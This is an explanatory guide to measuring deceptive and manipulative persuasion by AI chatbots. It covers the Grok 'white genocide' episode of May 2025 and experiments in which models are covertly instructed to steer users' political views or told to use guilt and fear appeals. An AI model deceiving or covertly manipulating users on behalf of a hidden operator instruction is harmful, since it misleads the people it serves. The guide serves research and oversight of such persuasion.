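# How to measure deceptive persuasion by AI systems in politics and commerce

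## What deceptive persuasion is and how an experiment measures it

Deceptive persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by making false or misleading claims, leaving out important facts, or hiding the persuader's aim or sponsor. Chatbots now answer millions of people's questions about candidates, products and health. The company that runs a chatbot can change its answers to everyone by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. Researchers measure chatbots' influence mainly with randomised experiments, which compare people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with similar people who did not.

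### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up South Africa. Users tag Grok in a thread, and it replies publicly. When one user asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then, with no transition, added a paragraph about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduced that paragraph. Questions about a baseball player's salary and the location of a grassy landscape drew similar paragraphs. A South African court had found three months earlier that the genocide claim was untrue. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within hours and someone deleted many of them.

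xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts from then on and to tighten its review of changes. It did not disclose the altered wording or who wrote it, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* pointed out. Asked by Fortune for an explanation, Grok produced a text blaming an order from xAI to accept the genocide story as real. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot generates an account of its own instructions in the same way as any other answer, right or wrong.

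To tell whether the episode changed anyone's mind, one would need to know how many people read the replies, which way the replies pushed them, and what those people would have believed if Grok had simply answered the question. Even the direction is unclear, because the replies differed. The HBO reply said that courts and experts attribute the farm attacks to general crime, and it expressed scepticism of "both narratives". The reply about the landscape, quoted in Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025), called distrust of "mainstream denials" warranted.

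### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which defines persuasion as influence over a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion. Rational persuasion works by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. In this scheme, deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. A chatbot that shames someone into signing a petition may therefore manipulate without deceiving, because shame need not involve a false belief.

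El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while making the client feel ashamed of their body. Most real conversations mix the two, so researchers have to decide in advance which tactics to count as manipulation.

Google DeepMind used the same scheme in 2026 to test one of its own models on 10,101 people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports those experiments, adds that rational persuasion has transparent goals. This excludes covert persuasion, where the user cannot see the aim (some studies call it "stealth" persuasion). A chatbot secretly instructed to promote a policy would not be using rational persuasion, even if it gave only accurate facts.

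Deceptive persuasion is a wider category than deception in the DeepMind sense, because it includes hiding an aim or sponsor even when the user ends up believing only true things. It is also easier to check, because an investigator can compare a transcript with the facts and the system prompt. Proving that someone deliberately caused a false belief requires evidence of what the user believed and of what someone behind the model intended. Consumer law sets different boundaries from both.

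A true statement can deceive by what it leaves out. As an example of rational persuasion with a harmful outcome, El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If the persuader knew about the allergy and kept quiet, every sentence would still be true, but the persuader would be letting the listener wrongly believe the meal is safe. A shopping chatbot does the same if it praises a phone contract's three free months and leaves out the two-year minimum term, and fact-checking each sentence would find no errors.

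A false statement also doesn't necessarily persuade. The reader may not believe it, may have believed it already, or may accept it without drawing any conclusion about how to vote or what to buy. The person who asked about HBO could well have thought the extra paragraph was a malfunction. A study of deceptive persuasion therefore has to measure both whether the chatbot misled people and whether it persuaded them, because neither result establishes the other.

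### Efficacy, propensity and exposure

People are often alarmed or reassured about persuasive AI because they read a measurement of one quantity as a measurement of another. Efficacy is how much people change in a persuasive conversation. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative or deceptive moves. Exposure is how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's plain-language account of its study, describes efficacy as whether the AI changes minds and propensity as how often it tries to.

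A model that uses manipulative tactics more often does not necessarily persuade people more. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and only to pursue a hidden goal in another. On public policy topics, 30.3% of replies in the first condition contained at least one of the tactics they counted, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, against 8.8% in the second. The two groups of participants did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less belief change, but they may not have caused it, since the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

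Persuasion can also have high efficacy but low exposure. The clearest case is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that starts from the Grok episode. The researchers built a chatbot, gave it to 3,160 people, and for some of them secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same policy. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (SD, the typical spread of people's answers), while eight weeks of the covert version moved it by 0.034 SD.

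In everyday use, the covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. This rarity only partly explains its weak effect, because the mentions were brief and did little even to the people who received them. The open conversation, by contrast, had high efficacy. A model's high efficacy in one kind of conversation therefore does not show that it will have high efficacy in another.

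Grok in May 2025 looks like the opposite case. Propensity was extreme for a few hours, when VentureBeat described the commentary as turning up in nearly every thread, but exposure was probably small for most individual replies. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between 7 March and 28 May 2025, a period that includes the episode. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies.

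That median is limited evidence about the episode. The sample excludes deleted posts, so it cannot include many of the replies at issue, and a median does not reveal the rare reply with a huge audience. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) suggests there were probably some of these. It collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025 and found an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply. An average that high alongside a median of zero suggests that a few replies got many likes while most got none, although the comparison is rough because the two teams sampled differently. Neither dataset measures what readers believed, so neither can show whether the replies persuaded anyone.

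### How a randomised experiment works

Nobody can observe what a person who read Grok's paragraph would have believed without reading it, so an experiment uses other people for comparison. Researchers recruit participants and use a computer to choose at random who talks to the persuasive chatbot, a procedure called random assignment. Everyone else gets the control condition, which might be the same chatbot without the persuasive instruction or a chat about something unrelated.

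Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, stubbornness, mood and even traits the researchers didn't think to measure. If people chose for themselves, those who asked a chatbot about immigration would already differ from those who didn't. With random assignment, the chatbot is the only systematic difference between the groups, so a later gap too large to be due to chance must come from it. The average gap is the treatment effect.

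Velez and colleagues could check this logic because two of their groups used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, after which one group was due to have the open conversation about basic income. Just before that conversation, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.009 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose two thousand people take part in a study of a proposed tax. Half talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the tax, and the other half chat with it about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. The average is 58 in the first group and 52 in the second, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 30.

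Treatment effect = 58 − 52 = 6 points

In SD units = 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 SD

Dividing by the SD lets us compare studies that used different scales. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income on a five-point scale, where their effect of 0.36 SD was about half a point. Dividing by the SD also accounts for how much people already disagree. If the SD in the tax study were 15, the same six points would be 0.4 SD. If answers follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, an effect of 0.2 SD means the person who talked to the persuasive chatbot will favor the tax more about 56 times in 100. With no effect, it would be 50 times in 100.

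The six points are an average, so everyone may have moved by six points, or one person in ten may have moved by sixty while the rest did not move.

Chance can also create a gap between the groups. Even if the chatbot did nothing, a gap of at least six points in either direction would turn up about one time in three with 50 people in each group, but almost never with 1,000.

The more outcomes a study measures, the more likely it is to find a false effect by chance. Suppose a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, and counts as a finding any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false finding is then 64%. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a study by filing a public, dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the outcomes. Readers can then tell which tests were planned and which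 were chosen after looking at the results.

The basic income study shows why the distinction matters. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the main result. Velez and colleagues say they thought of this analysis afterwards, and they warn against reading it as causal because participants' own behaviour during the study determined who fell into the group.

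### Why before-and-after change misleads

In a cheaper design, researchers leave out the control group and ask the same people the same question before and after the conversation. Suppose that both groups in the tax study began at an average of 50. The people who talked to the persuasive chatbot rose to 58, so without a control group the researchers would credit it with eight points. But the gardening group rose to 52 without hearing any argument for the tax, which means two of those eight points would have come anyway.

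News, familiarity with the questions, and regression to the mean can all cause this kind of drift. Regression to the mean occurs because some people who give an extreme answer are in an unusual mood or have clicked carelessly, and they tend to answer nearer the middle when asked again. A chatbot that argues against each person's existing view pushes answers in the same direction, so a study without a control group would count this drift as persuasion. Subtracting the control group's change removes the problem, because that group drifts too.

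Velez and colleagues found that participants' trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the researchers gave the chatbot its covert instruction. If the secret persuasion had started on the first day, with no control group, this rise could have been mistaken for one of its effects.

Opinion polls from before and after 14 May would be almost useless for measuring Grok's effect, because other events that week could also have changed opinions. On 12 May the first white South African refugees arrived in the United States under a new programme, which President Trump justified by speaking of a genocide. Journalists spent the rest of the week explaining that the claim was unfounded. To isolate Grok's effect, xAI would have had to use the altered prompt for a random half of Grok's users and then survey both halves. Even then, the other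 half could have read the altered replies, because Grok replies in public.

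## Choosing what the persuasive AI is compared with

A treatment effect depends on what the control group does as much as on what the AI does. In the invented tax study, average support was 58 out of 100 after the persuasive chatbot. Suppose the researchers had also assigned people at random to four control conditions besides the gardening chat, with these results (also invented):

| Control condition | Average support | Apparent effect of the AI | What the comparison measures |
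|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about gardening | 52 | +6 | Whether the AI persuades at all |
| Unmodified assistant discussing the tax | 54 | +4 | What the persuasive instruction added |
| Written argument for the tax | 55 | +3 | What conversation added |
| Campaign advert for the tax | 56 | +2 | Whether the AI beats existing practice |
| Skilled human persuader | 59 | −1 | Whether the AI beats people |

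The chatbot is the same in every row, but a press release could truthfully report either that it had a six-point effect or that it was less persuasive than humans, depending on which control group the researchers included.

*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Talking to a chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate than no intervention did, but no more willing than standard written health materials did. After 45 days, the parents who had read the materials were the most willing, according to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. If the trial had compared the chatbot only with no intervention, it would have looked like a success for chatbots.

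An effect can remain even when the control is strong. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* reports a field trial in which the chatbot led to more Covid-19 vaccinations than either a one-way reminder or no message. However, a ratio makes a small effect look large when hardly anyone in the control group acts. The chatbot more than tripled the vaccination rate compared with no message, but the gain was only 1.56 percentage points because fewer than 1% of the people who received no message got vaccinated.

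### A neutral chat

A neutral chat gives the control group nearly everything the treatment group gets except the argument. Both groups type to a machine, spend several minutes waiting for and reading its replies, and then answer the same questions. This matters most when the questions are about AI, because talking to a chatbot about anything could change someone's answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how discussions with six language models change people's views on twelve policy topics. Half of the topics concerned interactions between people and chatbots, so a quarter of the participants talked to a chatbot about travel instead.

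For other topics the format may matter less. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) used two neutral controls about board games, a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 and a single fixed message. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the groups. But each group had only about 300 people per experiment, which is too few to rule out a small difference.

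A neutral control, such as a chat about board games, is the right choice for testing whether persuasion works and how far it moves people. But almost any relevant argument should do better than this control, so a large effect against it doesn't show that the AI persuades people better than a leaflet would.

### A written argument

To find out whether conversation itself adds to the persuasive effect, researchers should have the control group read a one-sided text that argues for the same position. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments also used static text as a control, in the form of information cards.

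Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which uses questions to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds

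These approaches generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the board-game controls, although the motivational interview had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message. Differences in argument quality could have distorted that comparison, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence. The summaries were much the same across the four approaches.

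In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Their experiments included 76,977 British adults.

The two findings may be compatible. For GPT-4o, the 41% advantage was 2.9 points on top of an effect of about seven points. If a message moves people by only three points, a 41% advantage is 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues estimated that their experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. The conversations in the British experiments also averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so they may have contained more material than a 200-word message, and some of their advantage could come from the additional arguments rather than the exchange. Researchers could isolate the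 effect of the exchange by giving each person in the control group the same amount of text, such as a transcript of someone else's conversation.

### A campaign advert

A campaign that is considering a chatbot already has adverts, leaflets and phone calls, so an election authority that wants to know whether chatbots make campaigns more powerful should compare chatbots with those methods. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, one of the researchers on the British experiments, applies the same reasoning to harm in general. He argues that anyone judging a chatbot's effects should always ask "Compared to what?"

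Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made this comparison twice in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first experiment, the chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The researchers deliberately chose a strong control, a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students that had worked unusually well in earlier research. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Because three minutes is much longer than a normal advert, the second experiment used campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot still did no better than the adverts.

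A year later, three of the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people and concluded that the models outperform standard campaign adverts. The evidence for this differs between the parts of the study:

| Part of the study | Gain from the chatbots (pp) | Gain from the advert (pp) | Where the advert figure comes from |
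|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 | People assigned at random to a 43-second video |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 | An estimate from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the samples |
| Both issues, November 2025 | 11.8 to 18.7, depending on the model | None | The researchers did not include an advert |

These gains are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, measured against a placebo such as an unrelated video. Only the immigration result is a randomised comparison between chatbots and an advert, and it used a single video. The minimum-wage advert was meant to be part of the experiment too, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page. The researchers moved those people into the placebo group and took the advert's effect from their 2025 study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they reweighted the old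 sample to resemble the new one. The chatbots' lead on the minimum wage is therefore about four points without the reweighting and about eight with it, and the reweighting can only account for traits both surveys recorded.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement since 2025 to more capable models. They may be right, but they had also rewritten the chatbot's instructions, and its side of a typical conversation grew from 258–281 words in the earlier experiments to 614 in August 2025. To show that the models caused the improvement, they would have had to run an old and a new model side by side with the same instructions.

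An advert is also much shorter than a conversation. Comparing the two is fair if a campaign wants to know how each method affects a person who sits through it. The comparison is of little use for predicting which method would win more votes, because it is far easier to get someone to watch 43 seconds of video than to discuss politics with an AI.

### Human persuaders

Comparing AI with people shows whether it can do something that a campaign, a charity or a fraudster could not already do by hiring someone. The result depends on who the people are and how hard they try. A crowd worker on a flat fee has little reason to argue well. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) therefore paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers towards assigned answers. They also paid the quiz takers for correct answers, so being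 misled cost them money.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could measure every persuader against the same baseline.

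They recruited increasingly formidable opponents. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The top performers among the winners, debaters and canvassers could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. As first published in June 2026, the human persuaders' average gains over the neutral chat were:

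| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

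The AI's gain averaged 13.9 points across the first two experiments. The AI was about 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters. If the researchers had compared it only with random laypeople, they would have reported that AI was about three times as persuasive as humans.

The result also depends on which AI conversations are included. The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points when the researchers pooled its results from three experiments, but 6.0 points when they used only the experiment in which the debaters took part. The 6.0 figure is cleaner because the researchers randomly assigned people in that experiment to talk to either a debater or the AI.

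For the coaching, the debaters used a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To find out whether the difference in length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the AI had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

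The models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

New target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 60 with 40% of the sample collected, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The model's final average will then be 51 if it complies, although individual messages can still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

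Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that the limits caused the drop. But they applied both limits together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to its supplying more information. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and across the conditions the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from the length and speed of the messages, so the facts may not have persuaded people.

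Whether to restrict the AI depends on the purpose of the study. The unrestricted version is the right one for estimating how AI can affect people, because a real operator would have no reason to slow its chatbot down. The restricted version helps to explain why the AI has that effect.

### Donations to Save the Children

For the fourth experiment, which measured donations, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm whose fundraisers had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about a neutral subject, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because earlier experiments with petitions had suggested that packing in facts does little to make people act.

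In the June version of the results, people who talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the neutral group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The claim that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers comes from these figures. That ratio is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from roughly zero to 12.8 pence, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can give almost any result. The difference between Claude and the canvassers, 10.8 pence, is much better established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

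The contest also favoured the AI in some ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, so the researchers compared their best AI with an average canvasser. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions.

Hackenburg and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026 and gave it a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They warn in the revision that the result may not hold in speech or face to face, or against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. They also acknowledge that the chat interface may have slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they matter a good deal if the AI's advantage comes from producing more text in less time.

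The revision adds a follow-up survey from September 2026, which the researchers had not preregistered. By then, the effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much participants gave.

### The unmodified assistant

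When a company secretly instructs its chatbot to promote something, the natural control is the same chatbot without the instruction. Any difference between the groups is then due to the instruction, not to the model's general helpfulness or usual opinions. Velez and colleagues used this control in their eight-week study of covert persuasion about basic income.

The unmodified assistant isn't a neutral control, because an ordinary answer about a tax can also change someone's mind. In the table at the start of this section, it raised support for the tax by two points compared with a chat about gardening, and the persuasive instruction added four more. If the unmodified assistant had instead lowered support to 50, the instruction's effect would have been eight points, even with the same result from the persuasive chatbot. Someone investigating the company's conduct needs to know the instruction's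 effect. Measuring the chatbot's total effect on public opinion also requires a comparison with a neutral chat.

A hidden instruction can influence users by making the chatbot raise a subject more often or by changing what it says about that subject. Grok's paragraphs about South Africa were a very visible example of the first. Comparing the altered chatbot with the unmodified one measures both effects together. To separate them, researchers could add a third group whose chatbot raises the subject as often as the altered one but describes it even-handedly.

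### Issues, models and instructions

Even with the right control, a study of one issue cannot show whether the AI is unusually persuasive or people are easily persuaded on that issue. In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 moved a net 22.4% of people on immigration and 15.9% on the minimum wage under the same experimental procedure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. Their 2025 experiments covered 707 issues, which makes the average far less dependent on the choice of topic but leaves few people per issue. A regulator interested in one referendum would learn more from a large study of that question.

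The AI's lead over human persuaders also depends on participants' starting opinions. In the 2026 experiments, the lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly sceptical of the proposal beforehand and 3.7 among people who already leaned towards it. A study in which the persuader always argues against the participant's view will therefore tend to find a bigger gap than one in which the persuader argues for the same position with everyone.

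A study should record the exact version of the model and the dates it was tested, because versions with the same name can differ in how much they persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. The researchers think the two versions are the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them after pretraining.

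The instructions given to a model can affect its persuasiveness as much as the choice of model. In the 2025 British experiments, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same fact-based instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction appeared to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Testing GPT-5 with only that instruction would have underestimated how persuasive it can be by almost half.

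All these instructions assign the model a side. That is the right approach for estimating what a determined operator could achieve, and the models almost always comply. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le recorded only one conversation in which Claude declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both. But an effect measured with an assigned side is not an estimate of the influence of everyday chatbot use, such as asking about immigration, even when the model, the issue and the control group are the same. To estimate that influence, researchers have to leave the model on its default behaviour, as in *DeliberationBench*, where participants treated it as a discussion partner.

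## Measuring changes in beliefs, votes and actions

Researchers can describe the same treatment effect with very different numbers. In the basic income study, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, or about 12% of the five-point scale's range. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a ballot and counted only supporters as yes votes, the conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. All three figures are correct, but headline writers will usually choose the 21-point shift.

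### One question or several

Any single survey answer contains some random error, because people misread questions or tick 4 when an hour earlier they would have ticked 3. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging answers to several questions about the same thing. Velez and colleagues averaged answers to three questions: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should have a guaranteed income they can live on.

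How much this helps depends on reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's stable views:

Reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one question and k is the number of questions. If r is 0.6, three questions together have a reliability of 1.8 ÷ 2.2 = 0.82. Slips also inflate the SD, which makes effects in SD units look smaller. With these reliabilities, a true effect of 0.20 SD would appear as about 0.15 SD with one question and 0.18 SD with three.

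At the end of the eight weeks, the covert chatbot's effect on the three-question index was 0.034 SD. The seven weekly surveys used only the first question, and their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none distinguishable from zero. The gap between the final estimate and the weekly ones may be due to chance, because each estimate has a typical chance error of nearly 0.02 SD. It therefore doesn't show that the index detected an effect that the single question missed.

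An index can also hide which belief changed. In 2024, Massachusetts held a ballot on legalising psychedelic drugs. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned 193 people with moderate views to an AI that argued for a yes vote or one that argued for a no vote. They then asked about several related policies:

| Question | Gap between the two groups (points out of 100) |
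|---|---|
| The ballot measure | 22.7 |
| Legalising psychedelics | 16.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | 8.9 |
| Legalising synthetic drugs | 5.3 |
| Legalising cannabis | 2.6 (could be chance) |

Averaging the five would give about 11 points, half the effect on the question voters faced and four times the effect on cannabis. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance and also report each answer separately.

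The questions should also be about the policy, rather than about the chatbot or how convincing its message was. According to *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), people can like a message more without changing their attitudes.

### Five points or a hundred

On a five-point scale, someone whose support weakens slightly will usually tick the same box again, but small effects can still show up in the average. The covert chatbot's 0.05-point effect is the same as one person in twenty moving by one box. A slider from 0 to 100 records smaller movements, but some of those only reflect where the person happened to place the mouse. Random assignment prevents these slips from creating a false effect on average, though they still add noise.

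The meaning of a scale's endpoints matters more than the number of points. In their US election experiment, Lin and colleagues used one slider that ran from 0, strongly for Kamala Harris, to 100, strongly for Donald Trump. Two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that a 50 could mean equal support, equal dislike or no interest in either candidate. They also suspected that making people weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect. They conceded that a vote is also a forced choice, so the slider is reasonable for predicting votes but poor for learning what people think of each candidate.

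Separate ratings show some of what the slider leaves out. In the United States, the chatbots shifted people's preference between the candidates but had no detectable effect on how warmly they felt towards Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, the AI that argued for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, made people about four points warmer towards Conservatives than the opposing AI did.

People who start at the top of a scale also can't report an increase. When Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, the median answer was already 100%. Among Harris supporters who started below 100%, answers were 5.2 points higher with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump AI. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. The average across everyone therefore depends mostly on how many people started below 100%.

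Reducing a scale to yes or no makes the result easier to understand but loses information. On the yes/no version of the basic income question, the covert chatbot's effect was 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. From this result alone, a reader could not tell whether the chatbot had any effect.

### Strength and side

Another referee asked Lin and colleagues to look separately at people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, because a two-point fall from 51 to 49 means a person has changed sides, while the same fall from 100 to 98 means they have barely changed their view.

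In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted the people who switched sides. Among participants who began opposed to a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. These figures allow a comparison between AI and human persuaders, but the 48% alone doesn't measure the AI's effect, because some people near the midpoint of the scale would have crossed it even after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

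Counting only the people who switch sides misses anyone who becomes more or less committed without switching. These changes can affect turnout, since a supporter who grows doubtful may stay at home on polling day, and a lukewarm one may become certain enough to vote. Researchers can measure switching and commitment separately by asking which side a person is on and then how sure they are, whereas a single slider combines the two answers.

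### Vote intentions in three elections

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants rated the two leading candidates on a slider, chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote about it (half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead). The researchers put those answers into the AI's instructions and randomly assigned each person to an AI arguing for one candidate or the other. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in the US experiment, participants answered the same questions again.

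| Election | People | Shift on the slider (points) | Shift in stated vote (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These experiments had no neutral control, so each figure is the gap between people who talked to AIs arguing for opposing sides. If both AIs were equally persuasive, the ten-point gap in Canada means each moved people by about five points. Comparing that gap with an effect measured against a neutral chat would then make the Canadian chatbots seem twice as persuasive as they were.

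Slider points also differ from percentages of voters. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author, said the US effect was "a couple of percentage points" and substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign adverts. The slider and vote figures happen to be close in the US, but they needn't be. The experiment did not include an advert, so his comparison with adverts relies on other people's studies.

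The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris, but the experiments also used different AI models, which could explain the difference.

The table's figures for Canada and Poland come from AIs that were free to use facts. When the researchers told other AIs to avoid facts and evidence, the shift on the slider fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Withholding the participant's own answers from the AI made no clear difference in Poland.

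The measured effect depended a good deal on which round of the election people were asked about. Poland elects its president in two rounds, so Lin and colleagues asked the same people how they would vote in the first round, with all the candidates, and in a runoff between the leading two. The effect on Karol Nawrocki's vote was 6.3 points in the first round and 13.3 in the runoff, while the effect on his opponent Rafał Trzaskowski's vote rose only from 9.5 to 11.4. The researchers added the runoff analysis afterwards, but a runoff did take place, and someone who had asked only about the first round would have reported less than half of the runoff effect on Nawrocki's vote.

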